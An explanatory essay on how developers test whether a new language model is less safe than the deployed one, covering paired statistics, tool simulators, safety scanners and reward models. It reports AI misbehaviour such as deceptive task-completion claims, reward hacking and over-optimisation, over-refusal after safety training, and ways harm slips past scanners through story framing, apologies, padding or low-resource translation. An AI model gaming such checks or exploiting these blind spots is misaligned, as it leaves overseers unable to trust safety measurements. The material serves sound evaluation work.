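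Generating only one reply per prefix can also understate harms that build up over a long exchange. Suppose the candidate has a 1% chance, at each turn, of giving in to a user who insists on a false belief. Over 30 turns, the chance that it gives in at least once is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. A shadow run would correctly measure the 1% rate per reply. But once the candidate has given in, it may well do so again, and the run wouldn't measure this because each new prefix contains the current model's firmer answers instead of the candidate's. To measure it, the developer could have another model play the user and continue the conversation with the candidate for several more turns.

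### Running the current model again

The current model's logged replies come from a different environment than the candidate's, so comparing the two sets would be a mistake, even though reusing the logged replies would save half the computing.

Suppose the current model's logged replies contain invented facts 50 times per 100,000. The candidate invents facts 120 times per 100,000 in a test environment where the search tool often times out. When the developer has the current model answer the same prefixes in that environment, it invents facts 118 times per 100,000, so nearly all of the increase came from the search tool's timeouts.

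The current model therefore has to answer every prefix again, under the same conditions as the candidate and preferably at the same time. Comparing its new replies with its logged ones measures the fault in the environment, and comparing its new replies with the candidate's measures the change in the model.

This control works best when a fault affects both versions equally. If the candidate searches the web twice as often as the current model, a broken search tool will affect its replies more, and the comparison will still exaggerate the regression. When the current model's new replies differ a lot from its logged ones, the developer should repair the environment before drawing conclusions about the candidate.

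A second run of the current model in the same environment shows how much the labels change by chance. A language model normally picks each token at random from a set of likely ones, so it can refuse a request in one run and answer it in the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, five times at each of several temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is. At temperature 1, 12.6% to 23.6% of prompts received different labels across the five runs, depending on the model.

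Even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely token and give the same answer each time, 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts received different labels. Part of this came from the judge, which sometimes labelled similar replies differently. The rest probably came from tiny rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, found the same problem on ordinary benchmark questions. When they reran one Llama model with the same settings, 1.3% of its answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. With different hardware or serving software, up to 2.8% changed, with no sign that the model had become worse.

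Both studies used small open models, and Larsen's prompts were all harmful, so the rates won't carry over to ordinary traffic. But the studies show that a developer should expect some flips between two runs of an unchanged model.

### Deciding whether the difference is real

Because both models answer the same prefixes, the developer can compare them pair by pair. Here is a made-up run of 100,000 prefixes:

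| | Candidate harmful | Candidate harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Current model harmful | 20 | 15 |
| Current model harmless | 35 | 99,930 |

The current model gave 35 harmful replies and the candidate gave 55. The developer can check whether chance could explain the gap with a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test excludes the 20 prefixes on which both models gave harmful replies and the 99,930 on which neither did, since these don't show a difference between the versions. That leaves 50 flips, the prefixes on which only one model gave a harmful reply. If the versions were equally safe, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, so the split would be close to 25 and 25.

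McNemar's statistic measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

(35 − 15)² / (35 + 15) = 400 / 50 = 8

If the versions were equally safe, a value of 8 or more would occur about once in 200 runs (*p* ≈ 0.005), so the candidate is probably worse. A developer who treated the two totals as coming from separate sets of prefixes would get a *p* of about 0.035, much weaker evidence from the same data. The paired test is more sensitive because it removes the variation in risk between prefixes.

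Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact, one-sided version. It gives the probability of getting 35 or more heads in 50 tosses of a fair coin, which is about 0.3%. It suits a regression test because the developer mainly wants to know whether the candidate is worse, and it remains accurate when there are few flips.

The number of flipped scores is, on its own, a poor guide to whether a model has lost accuracy. Kübler and colleagues tested compressed versions of a Llama model. In one version, 8.7% of the scores flipped, but about equally in both directions, so there was no evidence of a loss in accuracy. In another, 9.0% flipped and accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points, which the test clearly detected.

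The second run of the current model helps estimate how many of the 35 new harmful replies would have appeared without the update. If it differs from the first run by 14 flips in one direction and 16 in the other, the number is probably about 15, though reading the replies one by one would not show which ones. A strong imbalance between the two directions would point to a fault in the test, such as a tool that broke between the runs.

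Chance can also make a repair look better than it is. If the developer tests a repaired candidate only on those 35 prefixes, some of the replies will be harmless only because the bad replies in the first run were partly due to chance. The original candidate would also seem to improve if it answered those prefixes again, so a fair test uses the full sample.

Dropping prefixes that seem unlikely to flip saves computing, but it can also discard real flips. Kübler and colleagues show that, in theory, leaving out cases on which the versions agree does not weaken the comparison, but no one knows in advance exactly which cases those are. When they removed nearly half of a large question set because the answers had never flipped in ten trial runs, they lost 11% of the real flips for one compressed model and 14% for another. In a shadow run, the dropped prefixes might include some that lead the new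 model to produce a kind of harm the current model never did, and evaluators could no longer use the remaining sample to estimate how common harm is in ordinary use.

McNemar's test assumes that the prefixes are independent. The labels for two prefixes from the same conversation are likely to flip together, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. This should rarely matter when the developer draws 100,000 messages from many millions, but it could matter for a small product with a few heavy users. The test also compares the scanner's labels, so a significant result could mean only that the scanner flags the candidate's new style more often.

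If the developer repeats the test for many kinds of harm, some will look worse by chance. With 20 categories and a threshold of 5%, an unchanged model would raise about one false alarm on average. Kübler and colleagues offer several ways to combine the results. One adds up the flips from all categories, which works best when the damage is widespread. Another takes the category with the strongest evidence of a decline and compares it with simulations of how extreme the worst category would look if nothing had changed. This method is better at finding damage confined to one subject. Accidental damage from fine-tuning can take either form, so a developer worried about it has reason to run both tests.

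### Replacing the tools that agents use

Some candidates are agents, which can act through tools as well as write replies. A coding agent might read files, run commands and send network requests, and a single task can involve hundreds of these calls. If an untested candidate made them on live systems, it could cause the harm that the shadow run is meant to prevent, such as leaking a password or deleting a customer's data. But the candidate cannot do the task without working tools.

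Williams and colleagues replaced the live tools with a simulator, which is another language model that receives each tool call and writes what the tool would probably have returned. If the candidate tries to delete a database, the simulator can report success while the real database stays untouched. A language model working from the call alone tends to give unconvincing answers, so they gave it four aids:

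- **The original conversation.** If the candidate makes the same call as the earlier model, the simulator can return the same result, including any network failure that occurred at the time. Such failures are worth keeping because they often provoke misbehaviour.
- **The code as it was then.** The simulator has a copy of the project in a container, a sealed-off environment where it can run many commands for real.
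- **A database of past calls and results.** Examples from other conversations show what a particular tool's output usually looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up real information but cannot change it.

They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, all with a complete record of the code. GPT-5.4 had done the original work and also served as the simulator, while GPT-5.5 was the candidate. To measure realism, they showed another copy of GPT-5.4 the real and simulated continuations of a task in random order and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

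That is a large improvement, but it shows only that one judge, the same model as the simulator, could not distinguish the two. A better judge might still detect a difference. For a safety test, it matters more whether a model misbehaves as often with simulated tools as with real ones. The researchers had GPT-5.4 redo its own tasks with simulated tools, and its misbehaviour rates were similar to those in the real records. OpenAI describes them as "just about, within error bars".

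The simulation is probably least reliable where a new version behaves most differently. Williams and colleagues note that the original conversation helps less once the candidate departs from it, and the simulator may have few examples to copy when the candidate does something the earlier model never tried. Read-only access also carries some risk, because a request to read a web page can include a stolen password in the address. The developer should therefore restrict which services the simulator can contact, and have someone read the tasks in which the candidate's behavior differed most from the original.

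## How do safety scanners turn replies into a harm rate?

In a shadow run, a version's harm rate is the share of its replies that a safety scanner flags, so the scanner's mistakes affect the rate. The scanner may also make more mistakes on one version than on the other, which can hide a regression or make one appear where there is none.

### How classifiers and graders reach a label

A safety classifier learns a policy from labelled examples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Qwen team at Alibaba built one by fine-tuning a general language model on more than a million labelled prompts and replies. Larger Qwen models supplied many of the labels by voting on each text. Some examples came in pairs with similar wording, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the classifier would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm.

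To judge a reply, Qwen3Guard reads the conversation and a list of harm categories. It then outputs a severity, a category and a label for whether the reply is a refusal. The categories for replies are violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, political falsehoods and copyright violation.

Other classifiers score each reply and flag it if the score passes a threshold. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), for example, uses 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for replies. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more harm. Qwen3Guard offers a coarser choice between a strict mode, which counts its middle severity, "controversial", as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe.

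The better mode depends on whose policy the developer wants to apply. Papers usually report accuracy as F1, a score that combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

On Aegis, a set of prompts with strict labels, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 91.4 out of 100 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On a set from OpenAI with more permissive labels, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode.

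A model grader reads a written policy along with each conversation and reasons about the case before giving a label. Qwen3Guard has no category for bad medical advice, so it could well pass the candidate's reply telling a user who had missed yesterday's tablet to take two today. A grader could catch that reply once the developer had added a sentence about unsafe doses to the policy. But a grader needs more computing for each reply, and its labels depend on how the developer words the policy.

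Some newer scanners combine the two approaches. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an open model trained to judge text against whatever policy the developer supplies. *UniGuard* (2026) compares its own scanner with PolicyGuard and DynaGuard, which are trained to detect policy violations, and with AgentDoG, which judges an agent's whole sequence of actions.

Williams and colleagues graded replies in Deployment Simulation with GPT-5 Thinking, set to reason at length. They tracked 20 categories, 11 for disallowed content such as hate or self-harm and nine mostly for deceptive behaviour, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing it. The grader labelled only the final reply, but for the second group it also read the candidate model's private reasoning. One of those categories, fabricated facts, applies only when the reasoning shows that the model doesn't believe what it tells the user.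 The paper says that OpenAI had already validated the graders for earlier system cards, the safety reports that accompany its releases, but it doesn't give the graders' sensitivity or false-positive rates.

### How accurate the open scanners are

The Qwen team tested its classifier and several older ones on seven sets of English replies:

| Scanner | Average F1 | Lowest and highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
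| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 83.9 | 70.5–93.7 |
| WildGuard 7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 79.9 | 64.2–94.7 |
| NemoGuard 8B (Nvidia) | 78.1 | 57.6–87.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 70.7 | 45.2–89.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B (Meta) | 67.5 | 42.5–88.9 |
| ShieldGemma 27B (Google) | 65.9 | 52.4–83.0 |

The comparison somewhat favours Qwen3Guard, since its average uses whichever mode did better on each set. Size seems to matter little, since the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 82.0. The wide range within each row probably reflects disagreement about what counts as harmful as much as it reflects ability.

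A scanner that doesn't match the policy can perform much worse than these averages suggest. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested commercial scanners against rules for particular fields. On UNESCO's rules for education, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail caught 23.1% of violations on average and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught 4.9%. Neither raised a false alarm, so a developer who checked only for false alarms would not have noticed the problem.

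F1 is also a poor predictor of how a scanner will perform on ordinary traffic, because precision falls as harm becomes rarer. A scanner with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate has an F1 of about 95 on a test set that is half harmful, but only about 26 on traffic where 200 replies in a million are harmful.

A developer also can't take the false-positive rate from a benchmark. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) reports rates of 10% to 22% for four open scanners on 50 harmless replies from a jailbreak benchmark. At 12%, a run of a million replies would produce about 120,000 false alarms. The rate on ordinary traffic should be far lower, since most of it is nothing like a jailbreak, but the developer has to measure it on that traffic.

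### How a change in false alarms can look like a change in harm

Suppose the current model writes a million replies, 200 of which are harmful. The scanner has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 180 of the harmful replies and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its 1,180 flags are right. The table compares this run with three possible candidates:

| Version | Harmful replies | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Total flags |
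|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 200 | 90% | 0.10% | 1,180 |
| Candidate A | 400 | 90% | 0.10% | 1,360 |
| Candidate B | 200 | 90% | 0.12% | 1,380 |
| Candidate C | 400 | 45% | 0.10% | 1,180 |

Candidate A is twice as harmful as the current model, but flags rise by only 15%. Candidate B is no more harmful than the current model, but its style triggers two more false alarms per 10,000 harmless replies, perhaps because it gives more warnings and so uses more alarming words. The scanner flags B slightly more often than A, and both increases are too large to be explained by chance. Candidate C is as harmful as A, but its style causes the scanner to miss half of the harm it would otherwise catch, so the flag rate doesn't change.

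OpenAI's graders probably raise fewer false alarms than this imaginary scanner. Williams and colleagues report that the graders flagged 4.6 replies per 100,000 for extremism in GPT-5.4's real traffic. Even if every flag was wrong, the false-positive rate for that category was only about 0.005%. But the measured rate for GPT-5.2 was 0.8 per 100,000, so about four more false alarms per 100,000 replies would explain the whole increase. The figures also don't measure how much extremism the graders missed.

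### Correcting the flagged rate

If the developer knows the scanner's error rates, it can work backwards from the flags to the true harm rate. The calculation uses specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the two sources of flags, harmful replies that the scanner catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

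flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 in an epidemiology journal, for estimating from a screening test how common a disease is:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the current model in the example, the flagged rate is 0.00118, so the formula gives (0.00118 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00018 / 0.899, or 0.0002, which is the correct rate of 200 per million.

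In practice, the developer has to estimate both error rates from replies that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval to the formula, along with a method for choosing which replies to label to make the interval as narrow as possible. For rare harms, the interval can still be far too wide. If people label 10,000 harmless replies, the scanner should wrongly flag about 10 of them, but by chance the number could easily be four or 16. Four would give an estimated harm rate of about 870 per million, while 16 would give a rate below zero. Reducing this uncertainty to 100 per million in either direction would take nearly half a million labelled harmless replies.

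*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows that the method can reach its limit at rates of a few percent. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. In a check on 164 pairs, its sensitivity was 87.1%, and it wrongly matched three of the 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%), a specificity of 96.8%. Whenever the model matched fewer than 3.2% of the pairs in a group, they had to set the corrected rate to zero. Harms in a shadow run often occur at rates hundreds of times lower than 3.2%.

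The formula also fails when the scanner flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a model grader that checked agents handling transactions in a live service. The grader caught only about a fifth of the known types of fault. On one set of conversations it flagged no faults, so the formula had nothing to correct. If a grader this insensitive flagged 10% of cases, the true share with faults might be anywhere from 29% to 56%, by the paper's rough estimate. A low flagged rate is therefore reassuring only if the developer has separate evidence that the scanner catches most of the harm.

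### Why the correction fails when errors differ

The formula needs each version's own error rates, but labelling replies is expensive, so a developer may measure the rates once on the current model and apply them to the candidate. For both candidates B and C, the corrected figure would then be as misleading as the raw count, though it looks more trustworthy. For candidate B, whose false-positive rate is really 0.12%, the formula would give about 420 harmful replies per million instead of 200. For candidate C, it would give 200 instead of 400.

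*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an equally serious failure with real data. Two model graders marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to exam questions. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind with one grader and 11.5 with the other. Correcting both models' grades with a single set of error rates put Gemma even further behind, by 33.0 and 21.8 points, and the confidence intervals excluded the true difference. Both graders were much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's.

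Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. With one grader, the interval ran from 64 points in Qwen's favour to 53 in Gemma's. A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the accuracy people found in a labelled sample of each model's answers, and uses the grader's labels on the remaining answers only to adjust that figure. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, though by about 14 points. It would be hard to use for rare harms, because at the rate in the example, a labelled sample of 10,000 replies would contain about two harmful ones.

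Fiedler recommends checking Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) for each model before trusting a correction. The formula divides by J, so a low value magnifies every error, and in biology J was only 0.09 to 0.18 for Gemma. He treats a high J as necessary but not sufficient, and this caution matters even more for rare harms. In the shadow-run example, J is about 0.9 and hardly changes for candidate B, even though B's false-positive rate rises by 0.02 percentage points, which is as large as the entire true harm rate.

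### Style, length, disclaimers and language

Scanners do make different errors on different kinds of writing. Eiras and colleagues took 100 replies from the jailbreak benchmark, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as formal news and as stories. People who labelled the rewritten replies agreed almost perfectly with the original labels, so the harm had not changed. In a separate test, the researchers left the replies as they were but added harmless answers before and after them. The table shows the share of harmful replies that each scanner missed:

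| Scanner | Original | Told as a story | Harmless text added before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

WildGuard was the most accurate scanner on the original replies, but it missed every harmful reply when harmless text surrounded it. The story style raised Llama Guard's false-positive rate from 12% to 18%. Each test had only 50 harmful replies, so a difference of 2 percentage points is a single reply, but the larger changes are too big to dismiss. If a candidate tells more stories than the current version, its measured harm rate could fall with one of these scanners and rise with another.

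The effect of a reply's length seems to depend on what the added text contains. The HarmBench classifier missed 94% of harmful replies that had a very long harmless passage added at the end. But *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found little effect from making replies longer without changing their meaning. In that study, 11 model graders compared 2,303 pairs of replies from different models and picked the safer reply in each pair. Rewording one model's replies at greater length changed its win rate by less than 2.5 percentage points.

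Apologies had a larger effect. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added an apologetic refusal to the start of replies that then answered in full, such as one that supplied tweets promoting a conspiracy theory. When GPT-4 Turbo compared the same reply with and without the apology, it nearly always rated the apologetic version safer. When graders compared replies from two different models, adding the apology to one model's replies raised that model's win rate by up to 15 points, and by more than 10 with five of the graders. One grader, Command R, instead marked apologetic replies down. Citing a made-up authority lowered the win rate by up to eight points, and a closing offer of further help had hardly any effect.

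These graders date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones that reason before they answer may be harder to fool. The order of the two replies also changed win rates by as much as 29 points, but a shadow run avoids this problem if the grader scores one reply at a time. Disclaimers are still a concern because new versions of a model often hedge more or less than old ones. A candidate that apologises before giving the same dangerous answer might appear to have improved.

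A scanner's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the reply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four scanners against 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models under various attacks. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the time when Llama-3.1-8B had answered plain harmful requests and 58% of the time when the larger Gemma model had. Changing the threshold could not fix this. The scanner examined in detail scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where guessing would give 50%.

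Those results exaggerate the problem for ordinary traffic, because all the requests were harmful and people labelled only replies that another automated scanner had already flagged, which removed most of the easy cases. But the results may be a fair guide to the flagged replies in a shadow run, which are also difficult.

Accuracy also varies by language. In the Qwen team's tests on replies in 17 languages, WildGuard's F1 was 74.5 in English and 44.4 in Arabic, while Llama Guard 4's was 66.4 in English and 46.8 in Arabic. Qwen3Guard's scores varied much less. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cautions that the data behind the newer multilingual scanners relies heavily on machine translation from English, which may not resemble what people actually write. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of scanners did best in English, where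 gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of 97.3, and warns that high English scores do not carry over to languages with little training data.

Models can also be least safe in these languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach in which translating unsafe English prompts into such languages raised their success rate at bypassing a model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. So a regression in these languages could be both more likely and harder to detect. Using the same prefixes for both versions doesn't fully solve this, since a candidate might answer in Swahili where the current model answered in English.

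### Making the comparison fairer

The easiest precaution is to freeze the grader by using the same model, policy wording, threshold and settings for both versions. Even then, differences in the candidate's style can affect how the grader labels its replies. A frozen grader can also label the same reply differently from one run to the next. Three of the graders that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested changed 3.1% to 5.7% of their judgements when rerun on the same task.

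The developer can deal with the style problem more directly than by estimating the false-positive rate if people read every flagged reply from both versions without knowing which version wrote it. In the example, they would confirm 180 harmful replies from the current model, 360 from candidate A and 180 from candidate B, which would show a real regression in A and only a change of style in B. Comparing the current model with A would mean reading about 2,540 replies, which would take roughly 85 hours at two minutes each. People also make mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that its researchers reviewed 90 labels from outside workers and agreed with 95% of them. The same people should label both versions, so that most of their errors affect both counts equally.

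Reading flagged replies would not reveal candidate C's additional harm, because that harm is in replies the scanner passed. Reading a random sample of those replies would hardly help, since only 220 of C's 998,820 unflagged replies are harmful and a sample of 10,000 would contain about two. A better check would adapt the experiment by Eiras and colleagues. The developer could take replies that people have already judged harmful, have a model rewrite them in the candidate's style, and see whether the scanner still catches them. Doing the same with harmless replies would show whether the new style causes false alarms. This tests only the features of style that the rewriting model copies, so it could miss a new kind of harm in the candidate.

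A second grader from another model family can reveal errors specific to the first. This matters most when a developer grades its own models, as OpenAI did, because a grader from the same family may share their blind spots. The Qwen team had a similar problem after using Qwen3Guard as a reward to train a small model, which could have learned to score well on that classifier without becoming safer. The team therefore measured the result with two other graders. Qwen3-235B, a large general model, judged 47.5% of the replies safe before training and 86.5% afterwards. WildGuard judged 64.7% safe before and 98.1% afterwards. The rates differed widely between the two graders, but both rose, which is good evidence that the model became safer.

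Agreement between graders can still mislead, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where the scanners were sometimes nearly unanimous and wrong. Three of the four scanners were each right on only 17% to 30% of the replies that all the other scanners had mislabelled, compared with 51% to 59% of replies overall. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that a panel of graders matched human judgements better than single graders did, but features such as apologies still affected the best panels' judgements. Disagreement is perhaps more useful, because the developer can use it to choose which replies people should read first.

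Graders also change, as developers improve the policy wording or replace the underlying model. A new grader can make an unchanged model look safer or more dangerous, so the developer has to re-score the old replies before comparing them with new ones. Williams and colleagues re-scored GPT-5's replies to the prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, because OpenAI had changed its graders since first publishing those results. Re-scoring is possible only if the developer has kept the replies, which conflicts with deleting users' conversations soon after a test. One compromise is to store a small set of human-labelled replies, with permission, and run every new grader on it. This can show that the grader has shifted, but the set will contain too few rare harms to recalculate the old rates.

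## What can reward model scores show, and when do they mislead?

A safety scanner flags only the kinds of harm that its training or written policy covers. A reward model instead scores each reply by how good people would probably find it, so a sharp fall in scores between versions can point to a fault that no policy mentions. But developers also use these scores to train new versions, and a candidate trained to raise a score will usually do well on it, even if it has become worse in ways the score doesn't capture.

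### How a reward model learns

A reward model learns from preference pairs. Someone reads a prompt with two replies and picks the better one, and training adjusts the reward model so that the chosen reply gets the higher score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use the standard formula, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

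Here *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) are the scores of the two replies. If the scores are equal, people are equally likely to pick either reply. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance of being picked, and a lead of 3 points gives it a 95% chance. The training loss for each pair is −log P for the reply that people chose. If the reward model scores that reply 3 points higher than the other, the loss is 0.05. If it scores that reply 3 points lower, the loss is 3.05, and training makes a large correction.

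The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the result. A score of 4 is therefore neither good nor bad in itself. Scores from two reward models are not comparable, because each model can have its own range.

Using reward scores to compare replies to different prompts is also risky. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the ranking of its replies intact but changes how they compare with replies to other prompts. Raw scores still seem to hold some information across prompts. When the researchers used six reward models to pick the best 30% of a pool of replies, subtracting each prompt's average score first made the selection worse, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. A shadow run can avoid the problem because both versions answer the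 same prefix, so any constant for that prefix cancels out of the difference between their scores.

### Reading the largest drops

For each prefix, the developer scores both replies and subtracts the current model's score from the candidate's. The mean of these differences shows whether the candidate's replies are better on the whole. It can rise even when a small group of replies has become much worse, as in this made-up run of 100,000 prefixes:

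| Prefixes | Number | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 99,800 | +0.2 |
| Questions about doses of medicine | 200 | −5.0 |
| All | 100,000 | +0.19 |

The dose questions lower the overall mean by only 0.01, so a developer who looked only at the mean would see a small improvement. The largest drops in score are much more informative. Suppose the changes within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. About 195 of the dose questions and 70 of the everyday ones would drop by 3 points or more. People who read those 265 pairs of replies would find nearly all the damage, whereas a random sample of 265 pairs would probably contain none of it.

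Real scores probably have longer tails than a bell curve, so more harmless pairs would show large drops. Running the current model a second time shows how many large drops to expect by chance. With the same spread, about 135 prefixes would drop by 3 points or more between two runs of the unchanged model.

The size of a drop in score doesn't measure the severity of the harm. A drop of 5 points means people would choose the candidate's reply less than 1% of the time, but a rambling answer could lose that often to a clear one. The score might hardly drop for a confident, well-written answer that recommends a dangerous dose, if the people who labelled the training pairs wouldn't have noticed the mistake. Human reviewers therefore have to judge the harm.

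There seems to be no published test of this method on mirrored traffic. Related work on mathematics and programming suggests that its success would vary between updates. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared ways of predicting which answers an update would spoil, using each to flag the 10% of requests with the highest predicted risk. In one update of a Qwen model, the new version's confidence caught 40.0% of the spoiled answers, and a signal that drew on both versions caught 26.7%. In an update of Google's Gemma, the new version's confidence caught none, and the signal from both versions caught 29.4%.

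### How well the scores separate safe from unsafe replies

Malik and colleagues tested reward models on 450 safety prompts. Each prompt came with one refusal and three replies that complied, and the reward model had to score the refusal highest. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and the 21 leading models succeeded 88% to 97% of the time. General language models acting as judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro at 88.1%, did somewhat worse than the best dedicated reward models.

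These results are less reassuring than they look because the test always counted the refusal as correct. A reward model that scored every refusal above every answer would get 100%, but in a shadow run it would score over-refusal as an improvement. Some people would also think a chatbot should answer one of the prompts, which asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun.

The test also provides little evidence about how reward models score harmful answers to innocent questions, such as the advice to take two tablets after missing one. The benchmark's factuality section is closer to that case, since the reward model has to pick one accurate reply from four. The same 21 models scored between 67% and 87% on that section.

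A developer can train a reward model to penalise both unsafe replies and needless refusals. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes preference pairs that rank a safe reply above an unsafe one when the prompt is harmful, and a helpful answer above a refusal when the prompt is safe. Testing the reward model on both kinds of pair would show whether it distinguishes harmful prompts from safe ones or merely favours refusals.

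A change of style can also distort the scores. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested 26 reward models and found that nearly all became much less reliable when replies used synonyms for the original words or were in another language. Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to replies from the language model they are built on. If a developer switches to a different base model, this bias could shift the whole comparison even if quality stays the same.

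### Separate scores for helpfulness and safety

A single score can hide a trade between helpfulness and safety. If the candidate's replies gain 2 points for being more detailed and lose 2 for being more dangerous, the total stays the same. Some developers therefore train two models, one on pairs that people judged for helpfulness and the other on pairs judged for harm. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, cite *Safe RLHF* (Dai and colleagues, 2024) as an example of this separation. In a shadow run, the two scores would help to distinguish the kinds of regression:

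| What the candidate does | Helpfulness score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmless question | Falls | Changes little |
| Answers a dangerous request | Often rises | Falls |
| Recommends a double dose | May not change | Should fall |

Experiments by Lee and colleagues show why the safety score isn't enough. In two training runs, they rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for safe replies to harmful prompts and for not refusing other prompts. The attack success rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 24% to about 5%. But the two retrained models refused 48% and 77% of a set of harmless questions that look dangerous, up from 18% before training. When a model grader compared their ordinary answers with the original model's, the retrained models won less than 20% of the time. Adding a helpfulness score to the reward raised the win rates to 44% and 47%, still slightly worse than the original.

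### Why training on a score spoils it as a test

Over-optimisation happens when training pushes a score so far that the quality it stands for stops improving or gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of replies labelled by the large one, then optimised a language model for a small model's score. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

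One of their methods was best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* replies and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. The gain in the gold score followed a simple formula:

gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the original model's replies and the selected ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 when *d* is 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 replies. Choosing from 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, raises *d* to 3.2 and lowers the gain to 0.66. For reinforcement learning, log *d* replaces *d* inside the brackets, and the gain again rises and then falls.

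Random error explains part of this. If a score is true quality plus noise, selecting the highest-scoring replies favours those whose scores were raised by noise. When quality and noise have equal variance, only about half of any rise in the score reflects better quality. This would exaggerate an improvement, but it wouldn't make quality fall, so the reward models probably also had errors that stronger optimisation could exploit.

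The gain from more preference data grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would therefore raise the gain by only about 40%. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same overoptimization problem in methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model.

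A candidate's high score on the reward model that trained it is therefore weak evidence of improvement. A large drop on a prefix is more informative, because the candidate got worse there despite being trained to raise that score. But replies that exploit the reward model's errors will appear among the rises, so the developer should also read some of the replies whose scores rose most. *Whether or Where?* (2026) reports that wrong programs outweighed correct ones among the highest eighth of scores in six of 65 cases, all six on one programming test.

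The obvious remedy is to score the candidate with a model that played no part in its training, but this helps only if that model makes different mistakes from the reward model used in training. Lee and colleagues trained language models against Jev, a commercial safety judge that outputs the probability that a reply is harmful, and used other judges to find harmful replies that Jev had rated very unlikely to be harmful. In the main run with Llama-3.1-8B, these missed replies fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all replies to harmful prompts. The harmful replies that Jev could catch usually fell faster, so in most runs Jev would miss a larger share of the harmful replies that remained.

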